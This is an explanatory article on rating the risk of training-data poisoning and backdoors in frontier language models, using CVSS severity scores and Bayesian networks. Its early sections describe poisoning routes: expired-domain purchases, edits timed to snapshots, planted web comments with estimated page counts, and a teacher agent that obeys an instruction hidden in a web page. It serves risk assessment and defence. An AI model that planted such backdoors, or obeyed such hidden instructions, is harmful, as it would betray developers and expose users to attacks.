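# Scoring the risk of training-data poisoning with CVSS and Bayesian networks

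## What poisoning is and what a risk score tries to measure

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The concern is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because their developers gather far more text than any staff could read and because many other products depend on a few such models.

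To decide which dangers deserve attention, teams that defend ordinary software rate individual flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which expresses severity as a number from 0 to 10. They can also use Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables with probabilities attached, to estimate the chance that an attacker gets through several steps in a row. Both tools draw on public databases of known flaws. Poisoning of frontier models has hardly any such history, and whether the same tools can rate it depends a good deal on which quantity they are used to estimate.

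### Poisoning and backdoors

Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred programming tutorials. The code in them is sound, except that the examples mentioning a particular freight company don't check that they are connecting to the right server. A developer crawls the tutorials along with the rest of the web and trains a model on them. The model then writes good code for other users, but when an engineer at the freight company asks for help, it writes a program whose traffic a stranger can intercept.

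The model in this example has a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, in this case the company's name. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. If the tutorials had skipped the check everywhere, the model might have written weak code for all its users, and somebody would probably have noticed.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a backdoor in AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. The trained model follows a rule π that turns an observation o into an action. If o contains the trigger t, then π(o) = π†(o), the attacker's behaviour. Otherwise π(o) = π\*(o), the normal behaviour. A test without the trigger shows only π\*, so a model with a backdoor can pass many ordinary tests, and good results on them are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

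### How data reaches a frontier model

The training-data supply chain is everything through which training data reaches a model: web crawls, public datasets, bought or licensed data, human labelling, machine-generated data and practice environments. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and its foreign partners, lists data as one part of a longer chain that also includes models, software, hardware and outside services.

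The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained a model on, which shows broadly where the data came from. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI took text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from its own crawler, GPTBot. It also used archives obtained through partnerships, private datasets from other third parties, conversations from ChatGPT and Codex users who had not opted out, and material written for the purpose by vendors and hired professionals. Older OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6, generated further data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, plus datasets from the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, physical texts,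 and data from Anthropic employees' use of internal models.

Developers then filter what they have collected. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), software usually extracts the main text from each web page, then identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a trained classifier that scores quality. These steps examine a document's form, but they don't check whether its claims are true or its code works. Zhang and colleagues ran the output of a data-poisoning service through a public pipeline for code, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real source code, although two-thirds of the service's samples contained defects. The large labs' own filters are private and may well be stricter.

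Pretraining uses all the data left after filtering to teach the model to predict the next token. Post-training follows, using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material: example answers, preference data (judgements of which of two answers is better), and practice environments (websites or software in which the model attempts tasks). A single bad entry therefore makes up a larger share of the data in post-training than in pretraining.

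### Where an outsider, a supplier or an insider could alter it

An outsider with ordinary web access can tamper with the data only before the developer collects it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, describes a method called split-view poisoning. Some public datasets are lists of links, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what the link returns. The agencies put the cost at as little as $60 for some datasets. The idea goes back to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, 2023). In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverses it an hour later.

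An attacker can also post comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set, and their method is a small example of the reasoning that a Bayesian network organises. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the step before it:

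- 3.4% of sampled Common Crawl pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of simulated comments survived the extraction of text from the page.
- 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters.

The product is about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. If that number is enough here, the attacker must try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

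That number assumes an attacker who picks pages at random. For one who targets pages with comment sections, only the 71.9% and 5.5% rates apply, and the same assumptions give about 6,300. The real number could be higher because the sample consisted of pages already in Common Crawl, some comment systems require a login, and moderators delete some comments. The filters were hardly detecting poison. Pages with their natural comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, so most of the loss falls on such pages whatever the comment contains.

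Boisvert and colleagues consider an attacker who poses as a data provider and sells recordings of an agent at work, a few of which pair a trigger with a harmful action. They also describe an attack through practice environments that doesn't require access to the dataset. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page, a "teacher" agent that the developer has sent to record examples obeys it, and the recording becomes training data for a new model. A model with a backdoor may also pass it on through text it generates for training. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the data removed the cruder kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

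An insider can change data after it has been filtered, or change the filters. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to guard data against insiders and network intruders from the moment it arrives. *Development-time threats*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, notes that data-processing libraries and training frameworks run in the same environment as the data, so a malicious software component can have an insider's access even if no employee is disloyal. OWASP recommends restricting who may edit preference data and reward functions (the rules that score a model's attempts in post-training), and having different people write, review and release changes.

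### Severity, likelihood and risk

The $60 domain purchase is alarming, but it shows only how easy an attack would be, not how many people will try one. Security practice separates the two, at least on paper. Severity is how bad exploitation would be and how easy it is, not how often it will happen. Likelihood is the probability that an event happens within a stated period or number of training runs. Risk combines likelihood with the size of the harm.

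In the simplest version, risk is probability multiplied by harm. A backdoor that would cost $100 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per training run has an expected loss of $100,000. A nuisance that would cost $1 million and has a 1 in 5 chance has an expected loss of $200,000. The backdoor ranks first by harm but second by expected loss, and without the probabilities there is no way to choose between the rankings. A cautious organisation might still put the backdoor first if it could not survive a $100 million loss.

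Public records of software flaws mostly concern severity. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly identified flaw its own identifying number. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, builds on that list. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), the NVD adds CVSS scores, details of the affected products, and links to advisories and patches.

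Even this system has not kept up with submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST staff added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, but since April 2026 they have routinely done so only for priority cases. These include flaws in the KEV catalogue, a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST also no longer routinely computes its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. Software still has a record of defects and a partial record of attacks, which an analyst can compare to estimate likelihood.

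### A Bayesian network with three variables

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. A simple network for one training run has three yes-or-no variables: whether the data the developer collected contains poison, whether the filter would let this kind of poison through, and whether the finished model has a backdoor. Arrows run from the first two variables to the third. All the numbers in this example are invented.

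| Variable | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data present | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Filter misses it | 0.60 | 0.40 |

| Poisoned data present | Filter misses it | Probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.500 |
| Yes | No | 0.001 |
| No | Yes | 0.001 |
| No | No | 0.001 |

The 0.500 probability allows for poisoned data that reaches training but doesn't create a backdoor. The 0.001 accounts for a backdoor introduced another way, such as by an insider working after the filter.

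A forward calculation goes from causes to effect. The probability that poison is present and gets through is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, and half of those cases end in a backdoor, which gives 0.006. In the remaining 0.988 of cases, the probability of a backdoor is 0.001, which adds 0.988 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The total is about 0.007, or a backdoor in roughly one training run in 143.

Bayes' rule runs the calculation the other way, from an observed effect to the probability of its cause. If engineers discover a backdoor, for example, they can use the rule to update the probability that the collected data contained poison.

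P(poison | backdoor) = P(backdoor | poison) × P(poison) / P(backdoor)

If the data is poisoned, the probability of a backdoor is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.3004. Multiplying this by 0.02 and dividing by 0.006988, the unrounded total probability of a backdoor, gives 0.86, so finding a backdoor raises the probability that the data is poisoned from 2% to 86%. If the engineers then establish that the filter would have caught such poison, the probability returns to 2%, because the backdoor must have come by another route and is no longer evidence about the collected data.

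The arithmetic is exact, but the 86% depends heavily on the assumed chance of a backdoor by other routes. Raising that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 lowers the 86% to 38%, and few people could offer evidence for or against that change.

The diagram's arrows are also assumptions. It has no arrow from poison to filter, so it treats the filter's weakness as unrelated to the attacker's choices. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run published filtering tools on the material before posting it. Such an attacker would mostly post material that passes. Adding an arrow from poison to filter, with a miss rate of 0.95 when poison is present, raises the forward result from 0.7% to about 1%.

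### A known defect and a possible act

An entry in the NVD describes a defect found in a named product. Other people can obtain the product, reproduce the defect and check the score, and there is often some record of whether attackers have used it. Poisoning fits this form badly because it is an attack that an unknown person might make, or might already have made, on a pipeline that changes from one training run to the next. The pipeline's openness to the public web is hardly a defect to patch, since that is how the developer gets the data.

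Outsiders cannot inspect the pipeline either. *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, reviews the summaries that the AI Act requires. It found that most developers who use Common Crawl do not say which version they used, and that none names the specific websites it crawls. AIAL's running list of grades, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. A few smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias, earn top marks, so fuller disclosure is possible. Secrecy offers some protection, because an attacker who does not know what a developer collects has to spread poison more widely, but it also keeps that information from outside assessors.

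This affects the three tables in the example to different degrees. A developer can measure how often its filter misses poison by planting harmless test documents, much as Graf and colleagues did with public tools, and can learn something about the chance of a backdoor by poisoning small models. The 2% for the presence of poison is harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues found output from openly announced poisoning tools in Common Crawl, but they knew which sites to look for. A careful attacker would not announce the site, and the developer can't learn how many such attackers there are by testing the filter.

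## CVSS: how a severity score is computed

An analyst can compute a CVSS score without knowing how many attackers there are. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns the system, tells analysts to assume that an attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. The analyst then answers a short list of multiple-choice questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and what damage follows. This seems to suit poisoning, because nobody knows the number of attackers, but FIRST wrote the questions for software products, and the possible answers for a poisoned web page give scores from 3.7 to 10.0.

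### The version 3.1 base score

CVSS 4.0 came out in November 2023, but many flaws still have a version 3.1 score, and version 3.1 scores are simple enough to calculate by hand. The main output is the base score, which is calculated from eight metrics and covers the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across organisations.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
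| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (with changed scope, Low 0.68 and High 0.50) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
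| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | No weight, but a different formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How badly the attack damages each | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

An attacker damages confidentiality by reading information, integrity by altering it, and availability by stopping a component from working. Scope changes when a flaw in a component under one security authority lets an attacker harm something under another. A security authority is FIRST's term for a mechanism, such as an operating system or a sandbox, that controls who may use what.

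The scorer looks up the weights and combines them, starting with an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If the scope is unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Base score = Impact + Exploitability

If the scope has changed:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

CVSS caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Scores up to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 and above as Critical.

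The ISS formula has the same form as the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, although the weights are not probabilities. Each further kind of damage therefore adds less. One High impact gives an ISS of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91. With unchanged scope, impact can contribute at most 5.87 points and exploitability at most 3.89, so impact counts for more and the highest possible score is 9.8.

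Constants such as 8.22 and 6.42 come from fitting the formula to human judgments of severity and have no meaning of their own. FIRST's working group for CVSS, the Special Interest Group (SIG), assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted them into low, medium, high and critical. With the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, it then adjusted the formula until the scores roughly agreed with the sorting. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values that it considered high may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

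### Scoring a poisoned web page

Suppose an outsider alters web pages that a developer will crawl, as in the freight-company example. The attacker works over the internet, needs no account with the developer and doesn't have to trick anyone, so the attack vector is Network, and privileges required and user interaction are both None. On a narrow reading, the attack damages only the model's integrity. Attack complexity is High if the scorer reasons that the attacker can't ensure that the developer collects a given page or that the filters keep it. CVSS users write these ratings as a string, here AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N, and must include it with any score they publish.

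Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

The sum is 5.816, which rounds up to 5.9 (Medium). With Low attack complexity (AC:L), exploitability rises to 3.887 and the sum to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5 (High).

A scorer who counts harm to the model's users may mark the scope as Changed and all three impacts as High. The ISS is then 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915, and the impact is 6.048. With High attack complexity, the total is 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.221) = 8.930, which rounds up to 9.0. With Low attack complexity, the total is 10.730, which is capped at 10.0. The table adds some intermediate cases. In every row the attack vector is Network, and privileges and user interaction are None.

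| Complexity | Scope | C / I / A | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unchanged | None / Low / None | 3.7 | Low |
| High | Unchanged | None / High / None | 5.9 | Medium |
| High | Changed | None / High / None | 6.8 | Medium |
| Low | Unchanged | None / High / None | 7.5 | High |
| Low | Changed | None / High / None | 8.6 | High |
| High | Changed | High / High / High | 9.0 | Critical |
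| Low | Changed | High / High / High | 10.0 | Critical |

The attack is the same in all seven rows, and only the scorer's reading of FIRST's definitions varies. Several of these definitions are hard to apply to poisoning.

A CVSS score assumes there is a vulnerable component, typically an application, module or driver. In a poisoning attack, this could be the crawler, the filter or the trained model, though the crawler, at least, is working as designed. The choice of component affects the scope. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application. By analogy, a developer's private pipeline belongs with the model it feeds, so the scope is unchanged. If the poison comes in through Common Crawl, an archive run by a separate organisation, a scorer could argue that the attack crosses a boundary before anyone uses the model, and this change of scope alone raises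 the score from 5.9 to 6.8.

Whether harm to downstream users counts is a bigger question. FIRST tells analysts to score the outcome "most directly and predictably associated with the attack", and only if they are confident the attacker can achieve it. In the freight example, an engineer has to ask the model for code, overlook the missing check and put the program into use before a stranger can intercept anything. An analyst could reasonably count only the change to the model. An analyst who also counts harm to the freight company can argue for High confidentiality impact there, but would need another scenario to justify High availability impact. The 9.0 and the 10.0 are therefore harder to defend than the 5.9.

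Attack complexity is rated Low when the attacker can expect repeatable success. Graf and colleagues put the chance that a comment on a random page reaches a training set at about 0.13%, which suggests a rating of High. Yet an attacker with an automated tool can post enough comments to expect hundreds to get through, which looks much like repeatable success. The metric also has only two values, so an attack that works one time in three and one that works one time in a million can both get the same weight, 0.44.

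Even the integrity rating is debatable. It is Low if the attacker cannot control the consequence of the change and High if the change has a direct, serious consequence. A backdoor that works as planned should be rated High, but the analyst has to score the poisoned page before anyone knows whether it will produce one that does. Rating integrity Low reduces the score to 3.7.

### Version 4.0: ranked groups instead of a formula

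Version 4.0 drops the weighted formula. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the SIG sorted some 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups of similar severity, called MacroVectors. The number comes from five characteristics:

- how easily the attacker gets access (3 levels)
- whether the attack faces defences or needs special conditions (2 levels)
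- how badly it harms the vulnerable system, together with how much the organisation depends on that system (5 levels)
- how badly it harms other systems (3 levels)
- how much evidence there is of exploitation (3 levels)

Multiplying 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 gives 270.

Experts compared combinations that represented the groups, and the SIG used their answers to rank all 270 groups from least to most severe. Experts also helped choose the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical in the ranking, so that the labels would stay compatible with version 3. The SIG then fitted the groups in each band into the available scores. The High band, for instance, has only 20 scores, from 7.0 to 8.9.

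A lookup table gives each group's score, which applies to the most severe combination in the group. Milder combinations score slightly lower. For each characteristic, the calculator measures how far the flaw lies below the top of its group, as a fraction of the group's full depth, and multiplies that fraction by the drop in score to the next group down. It then subtracts the average of these amounts from the group's score. In an invented example, a group scores 8.0 and the next groups down on its two characteristics score 7.2 and 7.6. A flaw halfway down towards the 7.2 group, but at the top on the other characteristic, loses 0.2, the average of 0.4 and 0, and scores 7.8.

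CVSS version 4.0 can rate a flaw differently from version 3.1 even when the scorer's answers are equivalent. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) quotes both scores for CVE-2025-1156, a flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands into a login form. With equivalent answers, it scores 7.3 (High) in version 3.1 and 6.9 (Medium) in version 4.0.

The revised questions in version 4.0 are an improvement for poisoning. They drop the scope metric and have scorers rate harm to the vulnerable system and harm to "subsequent systems" separately. Scorers can therefore record the freight company's loss without attributing it to the model, although they must still decide where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST also split the old complexity metric. Attack complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get around, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that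 arise from the way the system runs. A detector built to catch poison belongs under complexity, whereas a filter that removes low-quality text probably belongs under requirements because its purpose isn't security. Either obstacle puts the attack in the same one of the two levels, so the distinction matters less than it might seem.

### Threat, environmental and supplemental metrics

The base score assumes a reasonable worst case. Users can adjust it with threat and environmental metrics, and FIRST asks them to label the result by the metrics used: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base and threat, CVSS-BE for base and environmental, and CVSS-BTE for all three.

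Version 4.0 has one threat metric, exploit maturity. Its value is Attacked if someone has reported an attack or if tools exist that make one easier, Proof-of-Concept if demonstration code is public but nobody has reported an attack, and Unreported if neither exists. Without reliable information, the calculator assumes Attacked, so a lack of incident history does not by itself lower the score. For poisoning, a scorer could choose Proof-of-Concept based on published experiments. Attacked is also defensible, since Zhang and colleagues found the output of poisoning tools in Common Crawl.

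In version 3.1 the equivalent metric lowers the score by at most about 9%. Its weight ranges from 0.91, for an exploit that is only theoretical, to 1, for one that a worm may already be spreading.

The environmental metrics let the organisation that uses the system state how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and replace any base metric value that doesn't fit its set-up. For example, a developer that trains only on licensed books could change the attack vector. In version 4.0, possible injury to people can also raise the score through the environmental metrics.

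Supplemental metrics do not affect the score. They record, among other things, whether attackers can automate the attack, whether the system recovers by itself, how much effort a response takes, and whether one successful attack gives the attacker control of a few resources or many. Several of these describe what is most worrying about a poisoned frontier model, which serves many users and may need retraining.

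### A published default score

Few organisations have published a CVSS score for poisoning. *Data and model poisoning*, an entry in the security-testing company Fluid Attacks' catalogue of weaknesses, gives a default score. The company assumes a logged-in attacker on the internet, High attack complexity, and Low impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, these values give a base score of 5.0, which is Medium. Allowing for proof-of-concept exploits and an official fix lowers the score to 4.5, still Medium. In version 4.0, nearly the same values, again with proof-of-concept exploits, give 1.3, which is Low.

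The 5.0 is close to the 5.9 for the poisoned web page partly by luck. Fluid Attacks assumes the attacker needs an account, which lowers the score, and adds slight damage to confidentiality and availability, which raises it. Without the account requirement, the score would be 5.6. The expected repair time in the entry is 60 minutes. That may be realistic for a company that can delete a bad file from a small dataset, but hardly for a developer who finds a backdoor after months of training. Fluid Attacks notes that the score may change with context, and its default seems to describe a much smaller system than a frontier model.

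### How far raters disagree

Scorers disagree about ordinary software flaws as well as about poisoning. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users score common types of vulnerability, including the top three from the 2022 edition of a well-known list of dangerous software weaknesses. The participants scored some of the metrics inconsistently. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings.

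That second result is more troubling, because differences in training or employer can't explain why people disagree with themselves. Experience may not help much. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared how people with different education and professional experience scored flaws in CVSS version 3. A person's particular combination of skills mattered more than years of work or formal specialisation.

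Neither study covered poisoning, but there is little reason to expect better agreement there, since scorers must first decide what the component is. Publishing the string of answers at least lets readers see which answer caused a difference in scores. In the table above, changing one answer about complexity changes the score by 1.6 points.

### Severity used as a measure of risk

Critics of CVSS have objected to both the formula and how people use it. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2018), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* that FIRST had justified the version 3 formula neither formally nor empirically. They pointed out that labels such as low, medium and high express an order, but the formula converts them to numbers, then adds and multiplies them. The method doesn't establish that going from 4 to 5 is the same increase in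 severity as going from 8 to 9, or that a 10 is twice as bad as a 5.

NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* provides evidence that the formula represents its maintainers' opinions fairly faithfully. It compared the scores with the nearest scoring systems that conform completely to the SIG's recorded expert opinion. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest 0.40. This comparison can't settle the critics' question of whether those opinions correspond to anything measurable, such as money lost or systems compromised.

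Version 4.0 addresses part of the objection. Asking experts which of two combinations is worse uses their judgement better than tuning constants does, and FIRST lists two of the five critics, Allen Householder and Art Manion, as contributors to the new version. The final scores are still a ranking placed on a scale from 0 to 10, with no measurement of the distances between ranks. The experts also ranked combinations of answers about software flaws, and it isn't clear that they would have put poisoning in the same order.

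The complaint about misuse is easier to check against data. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, matched 400,837 public vulnerabilities with a list of flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. Of the 54,012 that scored 9.0 or higher, 626 (1.2%) had been exploited. Of the 1,733 exploited flaws, 188 (about one in nine) scored below 7.0, so an organisation that fixes only flaws rated 7 and above would have left them open. The scores do carry some information, since a vulnerability scoring 9.0 or higher is nearly three times as likely to be on the list as the average one (about 0.4%). They are still a poor guide to the likelihood of exploitation, and the list misses attacks that nobody noticed.

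FIRST replies that critics and users expect the base score to measure risk, whereas its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the score "Measures Severity, not Risk". CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding threat and environmental metrics before setting priorities. CVSS also excludes financial losses and the number of customers affected, which FIRST leaves each organisation to consider separately.

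CVSS scores are meant to measure severity, not the likelihood of attack, so the fact that most critical flaws go unexploited doesn't show that the scores are wrong. But some of the metrics do reflect likelihood. FIRST gives Network a higher weight than Physical because more people could attack over a network, and it defines exploit maturity as a measure of "the likelihood of the vulnerability being attacked". A CVSS score therefore mixes a little information about likelihood with information about damage, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Rules built on the scores add to the confusion. For example, the payment-card industry has required merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scored 4.0 or higher, which makes the score a pass mark whatever FIRST intended.

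For poisoning, neither 5.9 nor 9.0 can be treated as a probability. Some analysts still convert the exploitability weights into probabilities to build attack graphs. EPSS separately estimates the likelihood of exploitation from data on past attacks.

CVSS also has a gap in how it scores attacks with several steps. Longueira-Romero, Flores and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gotta Catch 'em All* that the official CVSS documentation has no rule for combining the scores of several flaws. Taking the highest score can rate a whole system as critical because of one flaw that an attacker may be unable to reach, while adding scores can give a system with many trivial flaws a very high total. Their method discounts flaws that are deep inside a system or unusable where it is installed. On an open-source industrial controller with five known flaws, it gave a score of 9.1, compared with 10 without the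 discounts. An attacker who poisons a web page needs the page to be crawled, pass the filters and affect the model's behaviour, but CVSS rates these steps as a single event.

### NVD scoring in 2026

Most people who use CVSS look up scores in a database such as the NVD instead of computing them. The NVD's workload is still growing. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been disclosed that year by mid-November. Besides flaws in the KEV catalogue, NIST's priorities include flaws that affect US federal systems and flaws in software that the government classes as critical, according to eSecurity Planet. NIST has also moved its backlog, which had been growing since early 2024, into a category called "Not Scheduled". Anyone can request analysis of a particular entry by email.

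For other flaws, the score usually comes from the organisation that registered the flaw, often the vendor, which has an interest in the result. NIST no longer routinely adds a second score, which was a useful check given how much raters disagree. Even when NIST does score a flaw, it fills in only the base metrics and leaves the threat and environmental metrics to the user, so most readers see the worst-case score.

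NIST is reconsidering the arrangement, and in August 2026 it requested comments on 30 questions about modernising the National Vulnerability Database. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reports that NIST wants a more automated system that takes more account of context. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) lists among the questions whether current severity scoring systems are sufficient for an AI-driven environment. The comment period closed on October 13.

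## Bayesian attack graphs: turning CVSS metrics into probabilities

CVSS has no rule for combining flaws, although an attacker often needs several to reach a goal. An attack graph shows the steps, and combinations of steps, that lead to that goal. Adding a probability to each step makes the graph a Bayesian network, called a Bayesian attack graph, which an analyst can use to calculate the chance that an attacker reaches the goal. Researchers usually take these probabilities from CVSS, although it was not designed to provide them.

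### From a network scan to a graph

Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, work through a small company network. A web server faces the internet, and a database server behind a second firewall accepts connections only from the web server. They build the graph in four steps:

1. A vulnerability scanner examines the machines and reports the CVE number of each known flaw. On the web server it finds CVE-2006-3747, in the Apache web software.
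2. The analyst looks up the number in the NVD, which gives the affected software, what an attacker gains, and the CVSS answers.
3. A program called MulVAL combines these entries with facts about the network, such as firewall rules, and applies general rules to them. One rule is that an attacker can run code on a machine if it has a remotely exploitable flaw, the flawed service is running and the attacker can reach it.
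4. MulVAL applies the rules again to its own conclusions. An attacker who controls the web server can reach the database server, so the flaw there becomes the next step.

*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) defines the three kinds of node in a Bayesian attack graph. Leaves are the starting facts, such as the existence of a flaw. AND nodes are actions, which require all their conditions to be met. OR nodes are states, such as control of a server, which the attacker can reach through any one of the actions leading to them.

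At this stage the graph shows which attacks are possible but not how likely they are. Singhal and Ou give each exploit a probability of success once its conditions are met, which is 0.2 for the Apache flaw and 0.6 for the flaw in the database software, MySQL. An attacker from the internet must exploit both, so the chance of taking over the database server is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The MySQL flaw's position in the network makes it much less dangerous than its CVSS score of 8.5 suggests.

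### How CVSS scores got into the graph

Researchers were applying Bayesian networks to attack graphs by 2005, when Liu and Man used them to model attack paths. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray criticise this early work in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* for never specifying how to obtain the probability of each step.

Frigault and Wang (2008) proposed a Bayesian network because existing methods treated flaws as independent, whereas exploiting one flaw can make another easier to exploit. *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network*, a related paper by Frigault, Wang and colleagues (2008), took its probabilities from readily available CVSS scores. It divided the base score by 10 to get the probability that an exploit succeeds once its preconditions hold. In its example, an attacker can use either of two flaws, each with a score of 3, to reach a third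 with a score of 4. The probability that at least one of the first two exploits succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the probability that the attacker reaches the goal is 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204.

Poolsappasit and colleagues dropped the impact half of the score, since they wanted only likelihood. They used three version 2 metrics, access vector (AV), access complexity (AC) and authentication (AU), which is how often the attacker must log in:

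Probability of success = 2 × AV × AC × AU

The probability of exploiting a vulnerability equals its CVSS version 2 exploitability sub-score divided by 10. The model also has a node for whether anyone attacks at all, whose probability the administrator estimates. In a small example, the administrator sets this to 0.7, and the attacker has two ways into a file server. The probability that the attacker compromises the server is then 0.61. If the administrator finds that the server has been compromised, the probability that the attacker exploited its remote-login service rises from 0.49 to 0.81.

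Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, kept the exploitability sub-score but fixed the attacker node's probability at 1. They argue that an administrator's guess at this value averages over very different attackers. They also find it misleading that, with a guess below 1, evidence of one break-in raises the probability of compromise for machines on unrelated paths. That second objection seems weak, because if it was uncertain whether an attacker existed, proof of one ought to raise the estimate for every machine. With the node at 1, the network gives the chance that an attack succeeds but leaves out the chance that anyone tries.

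### Combining steps with AND and OR

Suppose an attacker who wants to alter training data on a developer's storage server has two routes. One exploits a flaw in a web server, then a second flaw to get into the storage server. Both flaws have Low complexity, which has a weight of 0.71 in CVSS version 2. The other route exploits a single High-complexity flaw, with a weight of 0.35, in the storage server's remote-login service. For now, we treat these weights as probabilities.

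In an AND table, the probability is 0 if any condition is missing and the product of the steps' probabilities if all are met. The first route therefore has a probability of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.504.

In an OR table, the probability is 0 if no route is open. Otherwise it is 1 minus the chance that every open route fails. With both routes open, the attacker reaches the data with probability 1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.35) = 0.678. The four possible outcomes add up to the same figure:

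| First route completed | Second route completed | Probability | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.176 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.328 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.174 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.322 | No |

If engineers later discover altered data, and these are the only two routes, the last row is ruled out. The chance that the attacker completed the first route then rises from 0.50 to 0.504 / 0.678 = 0.74. For the second route it is 0.52. These add up to more than 1 because the attacker may have completed both routes.

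The multiplication assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. If the web server and the storage server run the same flawed program, an attacker who has broken into one can probably break into the other. If breaking into one guaranteed breaking into the other, the first route would have a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.50, and the goal 0.81 instead of 0.68. Frigault makes this objection to methods that treat scores as independent in *Measuring Network Security Using Bayesian Network-Based Attack Graphs*. A Bayesian network can represent the dependence if someone supplies the extra conditional probability. Muñoz-González and colleagues, like many others, assume the steps are independent.

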